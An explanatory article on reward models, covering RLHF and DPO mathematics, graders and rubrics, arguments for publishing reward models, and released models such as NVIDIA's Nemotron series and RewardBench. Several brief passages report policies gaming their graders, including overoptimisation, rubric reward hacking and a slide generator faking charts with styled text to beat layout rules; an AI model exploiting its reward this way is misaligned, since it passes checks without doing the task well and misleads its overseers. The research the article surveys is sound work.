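# Publishing Reward Models: Transparency about What AI Systems Are Trained to Value

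## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to publish one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Companies use reward models to train language models to be AI assistants. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model learns to score answers from a large set of judgements about which of two answers is better, made by people or by an AI system standing in for them. It therefore encodes much of what the developer has trained the assistant to aim for.

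Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers have historically neither released reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Some researchers have asked developers to publish them, along with the human judgements behind them, so that the public can check what a system learned to value instead of taking the developer's word. In practice, an assistant's values come from a chain of documents, datasets and networks rather than a single file that a company could hand over, and some recent assistants have no reward model in the classic sense.

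### How human judgements become a score

The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and later language models that summarise text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the language model against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented case, InstructGPT, the predecessor of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

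OpenAI began with GPT-3, a base model, which means it had learned only to predict the next word of text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write good answers to thousands of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a rough assistant whose answers people could compare. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a modest number of prompts yields a large preference dataset.

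Ouyang and colleagues printed an excerpt from the written instructions that annotators followed in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. It defines three aims (helpful, truthful and harmless), gives examples of each, and sets rules for conflicts between them. Annotators should normally rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher. The exception is an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, on a task outside high-stakes fields such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, annotators should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The reward model, however, learned from earlier labels, for which the same team had put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation.

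Shared instructions did not produce uniform judgements: annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

OpenAI built the reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. The reward model had 6 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest assistant it helped to train had 175 billion.

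Annotators supply choices, while the network has to supply scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the network gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

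Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Training goes through the comparisons and adjusts the weights so as to lower a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network scores one answer at 2.0 and another at 1.0. From the difference of 1.0, the formula predicts that annotators prefer the first answer 73% of the time. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores harder in the opposite direction. Over the whole dataset, the scores settle where they best predict the recorded choices.

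Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the predictions, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the assistant that training would ideally produce either. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, so that the annotators' own written answers scored zero on average. Outside testers can compare the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but a difference between scores on different prompts may be an accident of training.

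Training a reward model also discards the reasons for people's preferences. InstructGPT's annotators recorded whether an answer gave harmful advice, contained violence or expressed a moral judgement, but the loss used only their rankings. The strength of preferences is also unclear, because a predicted 73% preference for answer A could describe either a population that leans mildly towards A or one in which about a quarter of people firmly prefer B.

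Researchers can measure how well such a network predicts its annotators' choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by annotators in the fifth group. Both figures are close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

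### How the score shapes the assistant

In the last stage the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls the policy, the thing that acts. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model returns a score, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers that score higher. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and a policy under strong pressure can wander off into text that scores well and is worse (overoptimisation). Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from the starting point. The policy's training maximises

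average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The starting model is the language model before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from the starting model's. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

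policy(y) = starting model(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training takes the starting model's habits and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z is a sum over every possible answer and too costly to compute in practice, so developers approach the solution by trial and error.

The same reward model can produce rather different assistants depending on β. Suppose the two answers with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 are the only possible ones, and the starting model gives the higher-scoring answer 20% of the time. The ideal policy gives that answer 40% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. The starting model matters too, because an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero however high its reward. Someone who has only the reward model knows which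 way the training pushed, but would need β and the starting model to work out even the ideal end point.

The same equation also works backwards, and Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on that fact. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy and its starting model determine a reward:

r(y) = β × log(policy(y) / starting model(y)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of two language models:

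loss = −log σ(β × log(policy(chosen) / starting model(chosen)) − β × log(policy(rejected) / starting model(rejected)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this loss to train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a trial-and-error stage. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

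A developer that relies on DPO has no separate reward model to publish, but it does have an implicit one. If training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the implicit reward favours the first by β times log 4. Anyone with the model's weights from before and after training can do this calculation for any pair of answers. Without β, they can still tell which answer has the higher reward, but not by how much. For such an assistant, the two sets of weights and the preference dataset take the place of a reward model.

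### Graders other than reward models

By 2025 and 2026 developers were combining learned preferences with other sources of reward. Any source of reward can be called a "grader." *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the main alternatives to learned preferences. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, a developer can write a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge an answer on each one. The verdicts are then combined into one number.

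Even a programmed check involves value judgments, because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes, being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. A developer may also want to reward style, consistency or brevity, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets relative to correctness. Rubrics have the advantage of being readable, but they are still proxies for quality. In one comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training. This held even when a stronger model did the grading during training.

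*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers' report on a language model of that name, describes such a mixture. Rule-based programs check logic, code and instruction-following, and a language model verifies answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model (a language model that evaluates answers, rather than a network that only outputs a number) compares each response with a fixed reference response. The developers trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above and added a penalty for length. A different judge applies a rubric to research reports and returns one of three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

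*GLM-5* (2026), another developer's report, gives reasons for mixing types of reward. Rules are precise and easy to interpret but cover only what a rule can express. Generative reward models are harder to exploit but give more variable scores. *GLM-5* combines both with more conventional reward models and adds human-written answers to steer the model's style.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, departs furthest from the classic design. The team used rule-based checks or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it dropped conventional reward models, which output a number, and most of the human annotation they require. Instead, it wrote rubrics and had a generative reward model apply them. The model being trained is also the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its evaluations together. There is therefore no separate reward network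 to release, and the judge changes during training.

### What a developer could publish

So "publishing the reward model" can mean different things. The table lists the six main items a developer could release or open up.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the reward model | Run it on any text without limit or supervision, search systematically for inputs with strange scores, and study its internal workings |
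| Query access | Submit chosen prompts and answers and compare the scores, within whatever limits the developer sets |
| Preference data | Read the comparisons, count which kinds of answer won, and train a substitute reward model |
| Annotator instructions | Compare what the developer asked annotators to favour with what it tells the public |
| List and weighting of graders | See which considerations enter the reward and which of them prevails in a conflict |
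| Evaluation results | Learn how often the reward model agrees with human judgement and where it fails, as far as the developer tested |

An outsider with the weights or query access can run experiments on a reward model. Lambert and colleagues propose comparing its scores for potentially harmful and neutral texts, and searching for strings that score unexpectedly high or low, since a policy might learn to exploit them. They also suggest checking whether scores hold steady when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. None of these tests requires a conversation with the assistant. RLHF often runs in rounds, each with new comparisons and a new reward model, so a release is informative about a particular assistant only if the developer states which version trained it.

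Readers can check a developer's instructions against the annotators' comparisons to see how the annotators applied them, including where they made mistakes or disagreed with one another. Instructions from a different stage can mislead. For example, a reader who had only the excerpt printed in the InstructGPT paper would wrongly conclude that truthfulness generally outranked helpfulness in the data behind the reward model. Outsiders know of the difference only because Ouyang and colleagues state it openly.

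The list of graders and their weights is the least familiar item, and for current systems it may be the most useful. *CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating teaching materials, computes its reward for a slide as 0.6 times the score from a model that looks at the image plus 0.4 times the score from a set of programmed layout rules, both on a scale from 0 to 5. This formula tells a reader that gaining one point from the visual judge outweighs losing one point on layout. The rules went through five versions, each closing a gap that the policy had just learned to exploit. One revision added a penalty after the policy began to fake charts out of styled text, which the rules for charts did not catch. The team never compares scores from different versions, because each version defines its own scale. A published weighting would also need to be dated and matched to a version of the graders, and it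 would need to include the rubrics and programs themselves, because a reader who cannot see the layout rules learns little from knowing their weight.

Companies can be asked to describe their reward models without releasing the networks. Casper and colleagues drew up a list of disclosures for companies that use RLHF in high-stakes applications, to be made to the public, auditors or both. It covers how the company selected and trained its annotators, chose the examples they judged, and checked their consistency. For the reward model, it includes the loss function, how the company handled disagreement between annotators, and the results of an evaluation that includes deliberate attempts to make the model fail. It does not include the weights or the annotators' comparisons. Such a list is easier to apply to systems like DeepSeek-V4 than a demand for weights, because the nearest equivalent of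 a released reward model there would be the rubrics together with the successive versions of the model that applied them.

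## Why have researchers asked for reward models to be made public?

Researchers began asking for reward models to be made public in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The early advocates hoped for different things from publication, and one of the most persistent now asks for less than before.

### The first calls for release

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, made the broadest case. It distinguished capabilities, which come from making language models larger, from alignment, which comes from tuning a model to use its existing abilities in ways that people prefer. It argued that safety depends on speeding up alignment relative to capabilities, and that public reward models would help by making alignment cheaper.

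The author used the idea of an "alignment tax", meaning any extra burden of making a system aligned. The alignment researcher Jan Leike had split this tax into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one fit to deploy. A public reward model reduces the expense and the delay because a developer who can download one doesn't have to hire annotators and wait for their judgements.

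The claim about performance is more speculative. ChatGPT sometimes got the syllable count of a haiku wrong, and the author guessed that few of the people rating its poems were poets who counted carefully. If outside experts could add judgements to a shared dataset, much as programmers contribute to open-source software, the reward model would improve in fields where ordinary annotators can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The author expected this dataset to be better than any that one company could build alone, and so thought a company would gain more from publishing than it would lose to rivals.

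The author also argues that if reward models were public, many more people could look for ways the scores fail while the stakes are still low. The author then asks whose values should govern the future, and points to signs of political bias in existing assistants. The post's answer is that these values "should be visible to all" and that the public should decide on them, rather than single companies.

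A company can publish all the weights of a reward model and still make every decision about the next one itself, so the public could see the model's values without having a say in them. For example, ChatGPT wrote the post's concluding paragraph and credited the author with a claim the author had never made, that companies should compete to build the best reward models. In a footnote, the author said that with an open reward model they would have rated the paragraph down slightly. That rating would have changed ChatGPT only if OpenAI had chosen to train on it.

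Nathan Lambert, who then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, asked for something narrower in spring 2023. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models over the internet without releasing the weights. He complained that the reward model was the only part of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never had substantive access to, even though it acts as a filter on everything that reaches users. He cited a study which found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that the advice influenced users' judgements. He suspected that the reward model's scores were inconsistent in the same way, a guess that query access would let researchers test.

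Lambert also worried about what future reward models would learn from. A chatbot company can record when a user closes the tab halfway through an answer or asks for a new one. He compared a reward built from such signals to TikTok's video recommendation system, because both track what keeps people engaged, which may differ from what they would say they want. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a company is training its assistant to provide.

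Lambert thought the companies would benefit from releasing their reward models, because outside tests could help make the models more robust. He also thought that releasing a reward model would put less intellectual property at risk than releasing a base model, since other developers were already training on the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude. Finally, he noted that when a company publishes test results, it may have generated many answers to each benchmark question and submitted the one its reward model scored highest. He said OpenAI could easily have done this for GPT-4, but he didn't claim to know that it had.

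In Lambert's words, corporations were "telling us to trust them about models of our preferences". He later wrote in Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* that the "trust us" approach of many top labs "has little grounding in real security strategy". The same post also shows that companies don't always withhold things by choice. Hugging Face bought preference data intending to publish it, but its suppliers' contracts and legal discussions delayed some releases and stopped others. Lambert compared this to a shop that sells you a sandwich and then tells you whether you can eat it.

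### The argument in the research literature

Later in 2023, Lambert took the case further with Gilbert and Zick. Anyone can probe a closed chatbot and find an attack that works, even if its developer shares nothing about its own testing. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that no outsider can do this to a private reward model, which the developer may reuse to train its next system. A flaw in the scores could therefore pass from one assistant to the next, while outside testers see only its effects in each finished product.

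They also doubted that developers' own checks were enough. They wrote that, in practice, developers consider a reward model good when it is good for the downstream task. The usual direct test measures how often the model agrees with comparisons held back from training, and a good result is unlikely to show where groups of annotators were in conflict. Lambert and colleagues asked for "open or partially-open releases" and suggested that developers tell users which preferences a model is meant to have.

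In their paper, they warned that direct preference optimisation would make the encoding of values more opaque, because it removes the separate reward model that researchers want published. They added that fewer training steps might also leave less to exploit. The warning about opacity applies most strongly to closed systems, whose implicit reward outsiders cannot calculate.

Casper and colleagues gave three reasons for disclosure, none of which requires releasing a network. Details of large training runs would show what an organisation normally does to scrutinise its models. If companies disclosed their efforts to reduce risk, they could have more incentive to make them, and outsiders could find ways to hold them accountable. The third reason, which they considered most relevant to their paper, was that researchers can't tell whether RLHF is becoming safer over time unless developers disclose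 something about how they use it. For safety measures with details that others could misuse, they proposed private disclosure to auditors. They noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked OpenAI similar questions, but only in response to problems with ChatGPT.

These early statements are not independent, so they are better evidence of one connected group's reasoning than of a wide consensus. Lambert's first post links to the LessWrong post, Gilbert is an author of both papers, and Casper and colleagues thank Lambert for his feedback.

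### How the demand has changed since 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that people should be able to understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping that behaviour. Lambert welcomed the document and revised his request. In Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, he wrote that he had long wanted to see reward models, but that the exposure risk and complexity of releasing them outweighed the benefit to the few researchers who know how to study them. Preference data was often restricted by contracts with suppliers. A written specification was a more realistic request and would help more people, because it lets users and regulators distinguish the behaviour a company intended from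 accidental behaviour.

An example in the same post shows what a specification leaves out. Users had complained that ChatGPT was lazy and would write "your code here" instead of finishing a program. Under the Model Spec, answers should be thorough but efficient, within length limits, so a reader could tell that this was probably a fault. John Schulman of OpenAI, replying to a question on Twitter, said that the laziness came partly from a penalty in training for running out of tokens, the units in which a model writes. Nothing in the Model Spec indicated that the reward included this penalty, and Lambert said that Schulman's reply was the first outsiders had heard of one.

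Once a company publishes a specification, readers also need to know whether it is complete. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a LessWrong page on a later version, one contributor reported an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the public text was complete and final. Another replied that OpenAI should then say so officially in writing and commit to keeping the full text public. This request concerns a specification rather than a reward model, but readers still have to take the company's word.

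Researchers who study reward models directly have continued to make the scientific case for publishing them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) argues that reward models offer insights that are hard to get from either the base model or the finished assistant. It adds that nobody yet knows how reward models' quirks interact with the rest of training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whose opinions reward models favor, calls for continual monitoring of the latest reward models. The study's own limits show why that is hard, since the researchers examined only open-source reward models and gathered most of their data in the third quarter of 2024, about a year before the paper appeared.

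*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) calls for public standards and openness about the policies that models are meant to enact when they judge whether an answer is offensive or undesirable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls for disclosure at an earlier stage of training. Developers can also instil values, good or bad, through the text used in pretraining, so the paper asks them to disclose such interventions and to involve many parties in choosing which values to encode. If the method works well, an audit of the reward model alone would miss part of what shaped the assistant.

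The original demand is still largely unmet. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The shared expert dataset that the LessWrong author imagined would have required leading companies to share their preference data, but according to Lambert's lecture slides, they treat it as a "competitive moat".

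### Four aims that need different kinds of openness

Researchers who call for publication have four aims: to gain scientific knowledge, find faults, give the public a say over values, and hold developers to account. A release that serves one of these aims may do little for another. In the wider debate about releasing AI models, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists similar aims among the advantages of openness: external oversight, faster progress and decentralised control.

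Scientists studying how networks learn from preferences can use any realistic reward model, including one that never trained a commercial product. They benefit most from documentation. The foreword to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes teams spending four months reproducing a technique that someone at a closed lab could have explained in an afternoon.

To find faults in a particular assistant, researchers need access to the version of the reward model that trained it, but the whole public doesn't need a copy. Lambert's original proposal, in which approved researchers send queries to the model, could be enough if they are allowed to send many queries and publish what they find.

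The weights are among the least useful things to release if the goal is public control over values. A citizen who wants to know whether an assistant favours one side of a political dispute will learn more from annotator instructions or a rubric than from a file of several billion numbers, though someone with technical skill still has to check that the training followed the document. The public also needs a procedure by which its objections can change the next version, and none of the early proposals describes one in detail.

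Accountability is the hardest aim to achieve because it depends on what happens after the information comes out. A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Lambert's 2024 post describes transparency as "often a prerequisite for accountability".

### The accountability argument in four premises

The early advocates didn't set out this argument step by step, but their reasons fit together as follows:

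1. AI assistants affect many people, in ways that depend on what their developers trained them to value.
2. The reward model records what a developer trained its assistant towards.
3. Outsiders who inspect the reward model will find things that the developer missed or kept quiet.
4. The developer will then have to answer for what they find.

Publishing reward models makes developers more accountable if all four premises hold. The argument fails if any one of them is false, but there may still be other reasons to publish. For example, scientists can learn from a reward model even if no developer is held accountable for its contents. Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

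Usage figures alone can't establish that an assistant's values affect people, because millions could use it for tasks in which those values make no difference. Experiments would provide stronger evidence if they randomly assigned people to assistants trained on different rewards and compared their decisions or opinions. Large and lasting differences would support the premise. Finding that people mostly disregarded the advice, or that the effects faded within days, would weaken it.

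The claim that a reward model records what the developer trained towards could be wrong if the reward model supplied only part of the reward or the assistant did not absorb its preferences. To test the claim, researchers could alter a reward model in a known way, train an assistant on it and see whether the assistant changes to match. They could also train assistants from different base models on the same reward model. If those assistants held clearly different values, the reward model would be a poor guide to any of them. Interconnects describes a shift from a single pipeline with one reward model in 2022 and 2023 to recipes that, by 2026, train many specialist models and merge them into one. For an assistant trained this way, the record may be spread over many graders, and merging may alter the result again.

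Counting can partly settle whether outsiders find anything new. The supporting evidence would be faults that outsiders found in a reward model, that its developer had not reported, and that ordinary testing of the finished assistant would probably have missed. Without that last condition, the findings would support outside testing in general but give no special reason to publish reward models. The premise would look weak if developers released reward models and hardly anyone examined them, which is a real possibility if Lambert is right that few researchers know how. Results from published models may also mislead in either direction about private ones, because a company with something to hide is less likely to publish, and a company with more money may build better reward models than the ones available for study.

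Casper and colleagues argue that because RLHF optimises for human approval, many of its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. Annotators and the developer's staff could therefore overlook the same faults. Outside readers would have the same difficulty if they judged answers by eye. Inspectors who use systematic methods, such as scoring thousands of matched texts, are more likely to find these faults than members of the public who browse examples.

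The last premise has to be tested against how companies and regulators behave. Cases in which outsiders published a finding about a reward model and the developer then corrected the fault, explained itself to a regulator or lost customers would support it, if this would not have happened anyway. Cases in which a serious finding drew no response would count against it. So would cases in which regulators got the same answers by using legal powers to demand documents, because publication would then have added little.

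## Which reward models and preference datasets have been released?

Reward models have been publicly available to download since 2020, and by 2026 developers had released dozens. Most are research models with no known link to a widely used assistant. Developers used a few to train assistants whose weights are also public, so outsiders can study the reward model and the assistant together. None of the releases described here was used to train ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

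### Releases since GPT-2

OpenAI made some of the earliest releases, with language models much weaker than today's. For its experiments with GPT-2, it published the human labels it had collected and the code for training reward models on them. In 2020 it added a larger release from a project on summarising Reddit posts. This release contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries, and OpenAI's instructions include a command for scoring new summaries with a reward model. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that all the human judgements concerned Reddit posts, although the trained models also summarised news articles well.

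This release helped other researchers reproduce the method. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a pipeline built from scratch, lists more than 20 implementation details, and compares the new models with a 1.3-billion-weight model that OpenAI had released. The release reveals little about what ChatGPT learned to value, because ranking summaries of Reddit posts doesn't involve weighing honesty against tact or deciding when to refuse a request.

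In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic released the comparisons from its research on a helpful and harmless assistant, but not the preference model it had trained on them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still uses the copy of this data that Anthropic hosts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Anyone can train a reward model on these comparisons, but it won't be the one Anthropic used.

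From 2023, other groups published data and models meant for general use. The OpenAssistant project released human feedback, and the UltraFeedback team released a dataset of that name and a reward model, UltraRM. The Chinese developer Skywork published reward models and the preference pairs used to train them. Researchers now combine these sources. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes most of its 130,000 training examples from the Skywork and UltraFeedback data.

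*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares 27 public models, including InternLM2-20B-Reward and the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM from Alibaba's Qwen team. Some of the 27 are assistants trained with DPO or a related method, and the study treats these assistants as implicit reward models.

The chip company NVIDIA has published the most complete sets. It released a base model, a reward model and a finished assistant with its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It did the same for a newer design with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and for larger assistants with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has also released reward models, including those that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained for their experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025).

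The table lists the main releases in order of date.

| Date | Developer | What it released | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Human labels and code for training reward models | Research with GPT-2 |
| 2020 | OpenAI | 64,832 comparisons of summaries, code, and a reward model that others can run | Research on summarising |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Helpful-and-harmless comparisons, without the preference model | Research on assistants |
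| 2023 | OpenAssistant | Human feedback data | Open research |
| 2023 | UltraFeedback team | Preference data and the 13-billion-weight UltraRM | Open research |
| 2024 | Ai2 | Tülu 2.5 reward models (13 billion weights) | Research on training methods |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, about 10,000 human-annotated examples (HelpSteer2), and code, with a model licence that allows commercial use | Trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, also public |
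| 2024 | Skywork | Reward models with 8 and 27 billion weights and about 80,000 preference pairs | General-purpose reward models |
| 2024 | Ai2 | Tülu 3 preference data | Trained Tülu 3 assistants through DPO |
| 2025 | NVIDIA | HelpSteer3-Preference, human-annotated data in several languages | Trained later reward models |
| 2025 | Qwen | WorldPM-72B | General-purpose reward model |
| 2025 | Ai2 | Reward models with 8 and 70 billion weights | Research on evaluation |
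| 2025 | Skywork | Skywork-Reward-V2, in several sizes | General-purpose reward models |
| 2025 | Meta | Community Alignment preference data | Open research |
| December 2025 | NVIDIA | A 235-billion-weight generative reward model, the training recipe, and most of the training data | Trained Nemotron 3 Nano, also public |
| April 2026 | NVIDIA | An updated generative reward model of the same size | Trained Nemotron 3 Super, also public |
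| June 2026 | NVIDIA | A 550-billion-weight generative reward model | Trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, also public |

### Two chains that outsiders can follow

NVIDIA trained the Nemotron-4 reward model on the HelpSteer2 dataset. Most reward models learn from choices between pairs of answers, but this one learned to predict five separate ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum then combines them into one reward. NVIDIA found that this approach was better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. The separate ratings also let inspectors see whether an answer gained reward for being correct or merely for being long.

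NVIDIA then used the reward model to filter and rank text written by other models. It removed weak dialogues from the training data and ranked competing answers when NVIDIA had no known solution or programmed check to compare them against. An ordinary language model did some of this ranking at first, but it was right on only 54% of a set of hard comparisons, compared with 87% for the reward model. NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, and models generated more than 98% of the data for this stage of training. The reward model, trained on about 10,000 examples from HelpSteer2, helped to select and rank hundreds of thousands of others.

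The finished assistant learned from those rankings in two steps, starting with DPO on 160,000 examples. DPO uses only which answer won, so it pushes just as hard against a slightly worse answer as against a terrible one. NVIDIA therefore followed it with its own method, reward-aware preference optimisation, which also uses the size of the gap. The aim is an assistant whose implicit rewards for two answers differ by about as much as the published reward model's scores do. An outsider could in principle calculate both differences to see how closely the assistant matches its reward model. But NVIDIA ran this step three times, each time starting from the previous result, and its three released networks do not include the versions in between. An outsider can therefore compare the two ends of the training chain but can't check each step.

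Nemotron 3 Nano is a better example of current practice because its reward model is generative. NVIDIA built the reward model from Qwen3, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and a selection of votes from a public site where people compare chatbots. Given a conversation and two possible answers, the reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each answer. It then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

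The reward model itself learned through reinforcement learning. Its reward was

−10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in score 1 − error in score 2 − error in ranking

Suppose the correct labels are 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. A prediction of 5 and 2, with a ranking of 1, is off by one point in two places and earns −2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an earlier version of this method, reports that the model receives written guidelines with each comparison. The paper prints the prompt containing these guidelines, so readers can see the criteria as well as run the model.

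To train the assistant, NVIDIA had it write 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, to reduce the effect of any position preference. An answer's basic reward is the average of the helpfulness scores from its two comparisons. If two neighbours have the same score, the ranking is used to adjust their scores. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 2, which favours the first answer, the first rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5.

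NVIDIA then changed the rewards to favour brevity. The reward model scores only the final answer, and the assistant's reasoning had grown longer and longer during training. The correction gives the response with the shortest reasoning half a point more than the one with the longest, and applies the same rule to the length of the answers. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each earn a further half point if the response scores in the top fifth of its group. On a scale of 1 to 5, these amounts can easily reverse the reward model's ranking. Someone who downloaded the reward model without reading the report would not know that training also strongly favoured short responses. According to NVIDIA, the correction cut verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy.

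Some of the assistant's values came from training that didn't use the reward model. NVIDIA trained it on tasks with checkable answers both before and after using the reward model. Earlier still, it learned to imitate text from other language models. NVIDIA noticed that some of this text favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and removed it by searching for phrases such as "our values" and variations on "our nation" or "our party", a decision about political content that isn't recorded in the reward model.

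NVIDIA's reward model started from Alibaba's Qwen3, so it may have kept preferences from training that NVIDIA did not control. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models keep value differences from the models they start from. Even so, outsiders can inspect the base model, the reward model, the finished assistant and the rules that connect them, which is much more than most releases offer.

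The recipe changed in later versions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a version that uses the same human feedback data and the same kind of reward model, but compares every pair of answers. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and had the final assistant learn from them, which makes any one grader's influence harder to trace. However, NVIDIA has matched each Nemotron 3 assistant with the reward model used to train it, so inspectors know which version to study.

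### RewardBench and what its scores mean

Publishing a reward model is more useful when people have a common way to test it. In 2024, Ai2 released RewardBench, a set of test questions with a public leaderboard. Two of its creators, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick, had asked companies to release reward models the year before. Before RewardBench, researchers had mostly tested reward models on leftover comparisons from projects such as OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's assistant. Annotators disagreed about those comparisons so often that even a good reward model could match only 60% to 70% of their choices.

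Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, instead looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can verify. For example, one program works and the other has a bug, or one answer addresses the question and the other answers a slightly different one. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a point if the better answer scores higher, so guessing would earn 50%. The main test has 2,985 prompts in four sections: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The older comparisons form a fifth section with half the weight of each of the others.

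A model's overall score depends on whether it includes the fifth section, which contains older comparisons. ArmoRM, the best open model in the original paper, scored 96.9%, 76.8%, 92.2% and 97.3% on the four main sections and 74.3% on the fifth. Its overall score is 89.0% with the fifth section and 90.8% without it. NVIDIA's 92.0% for the Nemotron-4 reward model leaves that section out, so the comparable ArmoRM score is 90.8%.

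The safety section contains value judgements as well as facts. In some pairs the correct answer is a refusal, and in 250 others it is a helpful reply to a harmless question that contains an alarming word. Most people would probably agree with these choices, but the score measures how closely the reward model matches the judgements of the people who built the test. It doesn't measure how the model treats questions on which the public is divided.

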